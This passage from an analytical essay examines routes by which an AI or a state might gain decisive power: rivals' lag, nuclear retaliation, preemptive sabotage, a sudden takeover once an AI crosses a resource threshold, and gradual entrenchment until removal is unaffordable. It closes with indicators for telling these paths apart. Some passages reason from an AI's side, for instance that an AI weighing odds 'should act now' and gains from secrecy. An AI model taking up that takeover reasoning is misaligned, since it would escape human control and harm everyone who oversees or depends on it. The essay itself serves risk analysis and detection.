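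In the discussion of *How far behind are open models*, a commenter calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro could count as five months behind closed models or as eight to nine, depending on which ones it was compared with. All these comparisons also leave out models that a company has built but not released, which would be most of the models in a hoarding project.

How much a three-month lead matters depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every year, the leader is only about 19% ahead, but if it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of eight. This is one way to understand what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect that once AI does most AI research, progress will accelerate so much that even a small lead becomes insurmountable. The shortest lead Kokotajlo considered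 sufficient, about four months, is not much longer than the present lag, which Raschka puts at 93 days. So the present lag would be reassuring only if progress stayed well below the fastest rate that Kokotajlo considered.

Selling access to a model can help rivals keep up, because they can train their own models on the answers they buy, a method called distillation. In July 2026, less than a week after the release of Kimi K3, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were doing this illicitly, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on US companies' use of Chinese models. *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, on the Japanese site @IT, reports that by the end of that week 235 companies had signed a letter against restricting open models. On one service that gives businesses access to many models, Chinese models' share of use had risen from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63%. A government that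 wants to restrict a technology may therefore face opposition from many of its own companies.

A rival that downloads a model still needs chips to run it, so diffusion erodes a lead in ideas much faster than a lead in factories and data centres.

### The ability to strike back

A rival far poorer than its attacker may still be able to inflict unbearable damage, even if the attacker wins. Goldstein and Salib (2025) note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that during the Cold War, each superpower could expect that if it attacked, the other would destroy it in a second strike. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to change this.

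North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares wars between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the larger and more skilful side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more may outbid the richer one. On this view, even an enormous economic boom would not let a country seize a nuclear-armed rival's territory.

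An attacker could escape retaliation by destroying all of a rival's weapons at once or by building an almost perfect defence. Suppose the rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is about 13%. If the attacker has a 99.9% chance of disabling each weapon, the chance that none survives is 82%, which still leaves nearly one chance in five of losing a city. Fearon adds that nobody can test such an attack beforehand, that thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and that the rival can respond with concealment and decoys. The attacker therefore can't rely on feedback.

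Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are less sure that rivals will still be able to retaliate. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would give it complete control over rivals' fate. They think AI might make a monopoly possible by helping to find hidden forces or intercept missiles. Pimpale's more general requirement is that a decisive advantage must remove a rival's will or ability to retaliate, or the harm that retaliation would cause.

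Retaliation looks like a strong barrier to dominance by a country, but a weaker one to dominance by an AI such as the shipping company's. The AI has no cities and may not care about anyone else's, so a threat to destroy cities may not deter it. A victim also may not know whom to blame. But the AI needs electricity, spare parts and people to keep its hardware running, and a war could deprive it of all three. Fearon writes about states and claims no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves.

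Pimpale plans to examine a list of possible routes to dominance, including disarming strikes, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical weapons, cyberweapons, capture of industry, social engineering, nanotechnology, and routes nobody has thought of yet. Weapons might destroy a great deal without making anyone obey, and the survivors would have strong reason to resist. Taking over an industry or persuading officials may provoke nobody for years, but people could change their minds during that time.

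The categories also differ in whether their owner can reveal them. A state with nuclear weapons can get its way by threatening to use them. Pimpale points out that a hidden capability is useless as a threat if others could easily neutralise it, so its owner can gain from it only by using it. A private agent mostly has to rely on such capabilities, because any government would confiscate its weapons. An AI in this position therefore can't improvise cautiously by showing a little of its strength, observing the reaction, and then deciding how far to go.

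### Would rivals attack first?

Rivals can act before an advantage is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states will sabotage any project that seems close to giving a competitor dominance, because either the competitor or a superintelligence it failed to control could threaten their survival. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. States could escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. A project would have difficulty protecting itself, since a large data centre would take three to five times as long to build deep underground.

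Whether states would really do this is uncertain. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes the case of China sabotaging the United States and breaks the argument into three conditions:

| Condition | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects a US superintelligence to disempower it almost completely | about 70% |
| It then carries out attacks that delay US development by at least six months | about 60% |
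| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |
| All of them hold | about 25% |

A country considering an attack has to fear escalation, and it may think it can catch up without one. If it expects to close the three-month lag soon, it has little reason to start a war. Delaney also notes the lack of a clear red line. The leading country could expand its data centres gradually, so that its rivals never have an obvious moment to act, though a rival could use small acts of sabotage to show what it won't tolerate.

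*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither is likely to have intelligence reliable enough to justify a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that such a standoff could last only if security at AI projects stayed within a narrow range, strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for rival governments to see what was happening and interfere.

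Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suspect that leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and hesitate to fight a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But they add that states have started wars for fear of being overtaken, and that an obvious intelligence explosion could change leaders' minds.

These papers all consider a national project. An AI that accumulates resources without a plan is harder to deter, because there may be no bid for dominance to discover. Inspectors could read every document at the shipping company and find only a profitable business. But a government would not have to prove intent before acting, since the June order shows that it can restrict an AI because of what the AI is able to do. The AI's accumulation of money or chips, or ministers' growing dependence on it, may be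 enough to alarm someone.

### Crossing a threshold before anyone reacts

A sudden takeover succeeds if, after the first convincing warning, the AI becomes too strong to stop before its opponents can agree and act. Suppose the warning comes when the AI has 5% of the world's resources, it becomes too strong to stop at 50%, and its opponents need two years to respond. If the ratio of the AI's resources to everyone else's doubles each year, the opponents have more than two years to spare. If the ratio grows tenfold each year, they are about nine months too late.

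Secrecy and discoveries that make something the AI already owns far more valuable both help it by delaying its rivals' warning. Christiano imagines a company whose share of the world's resources jumps because AI research suddenly becomes what matters most. Rivals couldn't see this jump in the company's bank balance. They would have to notice that its assets had become more valuable, and the company may understand that before they do.

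The AI also has to decide when to act. Tarsney's argument is most useful for predicting the AI's choice at this point, when it has a real chance of near-absolute power. Waiting might improve its odds but also gives others time to stop it. Suppose an attempt today would succeed 60% of the time and an attempt in a year 90% of the time, but there is a 40% risk that someone blocks the attempt before then. Waiting then gives a 54% chance of success, so the AI should act now. Pimpale likewise expects an agent with rivals to take the first workable route it finds. Rendall and colleagues describe the same pressure on people, who may want to shut the AI down before it can resist. Each side may then have a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

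An AI with no detailed plan will struggle to estimate its chance of success, because it can't test its odds beforehand. If it acts believing the chance is 60% when it is really 6%, it will probably lose in a day what it took years to accumulate.

### When nobody can afford to reverse it

Gradual entrenchment needs no such moment, because the AI's influence grows until no one is willing to accept the consequences of removing it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how this might happen without anyone choosing it. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions lose to those that allow it. Managers then need more AI to keep up with the pace AI has set, people lose the skills to take over, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid.

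Suppose a port would pay up to $30 million to take its traffic scheduling back from the shipping company's AI. Doing so would cost $5 million in the first year, and $10 million more each year after that as trained staff leave and the port replaces its old equipment. The cost would reach $25 million in the third year and $35 million in the fourth, when it would no longer be worth paying. The port could pass this point without anyone noticing, and the AI would only have to keep doing the job well, without foreseeing the date or the figures.

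Competition makes reversal harder still. A port that takes back control may lose ships to ports that have kept the faster system. If every port acted together, none would lose traffic, but nobody is in charge of them all. Armies face the same problem with more at stake. A general who distrusts an automated defence system may still refuse to give it up while the neighbouring country has one.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning to whole societies and argue that people can lose influence even if no AI system seeks power. Economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, governments and companies have less reason to serve those interests, and people have less leverage over them. A loss of influence in one area can spread to others, for example when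 firms that earn their profits from AI use the money to influence legislation.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between decisive and accumulative AI risks. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms that weaken a society's institutions and trust, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Efforts to prevent a single catastrophe may do little about these smaller harms, each of which can look tolerable when it occurs.

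These accounts make loss of control without a plan easier to believe than accounts of a sudden takeover do, but they give weaker support to the claim about decisive strategic advantage. If every ministry depends on AI but the systems come from ten companies and pursue different goals, people may lose control without any single agent gaining it. A collapse of the kind Kasirzadeh describes may leave nobody in charge.

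Even an indispensable AI's influence would be limited in scope. If it used its position at the port for something the port's owners hated, they would be willing to pay more to remove it, perhaps $300 million instead of $30 million, and removing it would be worth the cost again. To become dominant, it would have to make its removal impossible and not just expensive.

People also have longer to respond to a slow process. In the summer of 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of the most capable models in the world, and customers managed without them for 19 days. Other models were available during that time, and doing without all of them would be harder.

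### Telling the paths apart

Growing revenue and falling costs are less informative than other observations, because they would be compatible with an AI gaining a decisive advantage suddenly, gaining it gradually, or just running a good business.

| What to watch | Before a sudden takeover | During gradual entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's best systems | It keeps them for its own use | It sells them as widely as it can |
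| Rivals' distance behind the leader | Grows, at least in its effects | May stay small |
| Computing power | Outsiders can't account for a growing share | Most of it openly serves businesses and governments |
| Cost of doing without AI for a month | Changes little | Rises every year |
| People who could do the work themselves | Still there | Leaving or losing practice |
| Officials overruling AI recommendations | Continue to do so | Keep the right but seldom use it |

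Governments could measure some of these things now. Another chapter of the Perry World House volume suggests recording how companies and countries use their computing power and keeping the amount unaccounted for, or "dark compute", small. A sudden rise in dark compute would be a reason to look for a hidden project, as would a leading company's decision to stop selling its best model while still buying chips. Dark compute would be a poor sign of entrenchment, though, because the AI a ministry depends on runs in known data centres.

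Entrenchment is easier to detect by trying to undo it than by counting how often officials overrule an AI adviser, since officials who rarely overrule it may be agreeing with good advice. A ministry could work without its adviser for one week each year and record what went wrong. If the week causes twice as much disruption every year, the ministry is losing its ability to do without the system, even if all the system's recommendations have been excellent.

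The two processes can also combine. If half the world depends on an AI, fewer people may be willing or able to resist it, which would lower the threshold for a sudden takeover. Kokotajlo has argued that the important date is when people lose the ability to change the outcome, which may come well before any visible takeover. If a port discovers in its fourth year of using the AI that it can't manage without it, an attempt by the AI to seize control in the tenth year might meet very little opposition there.
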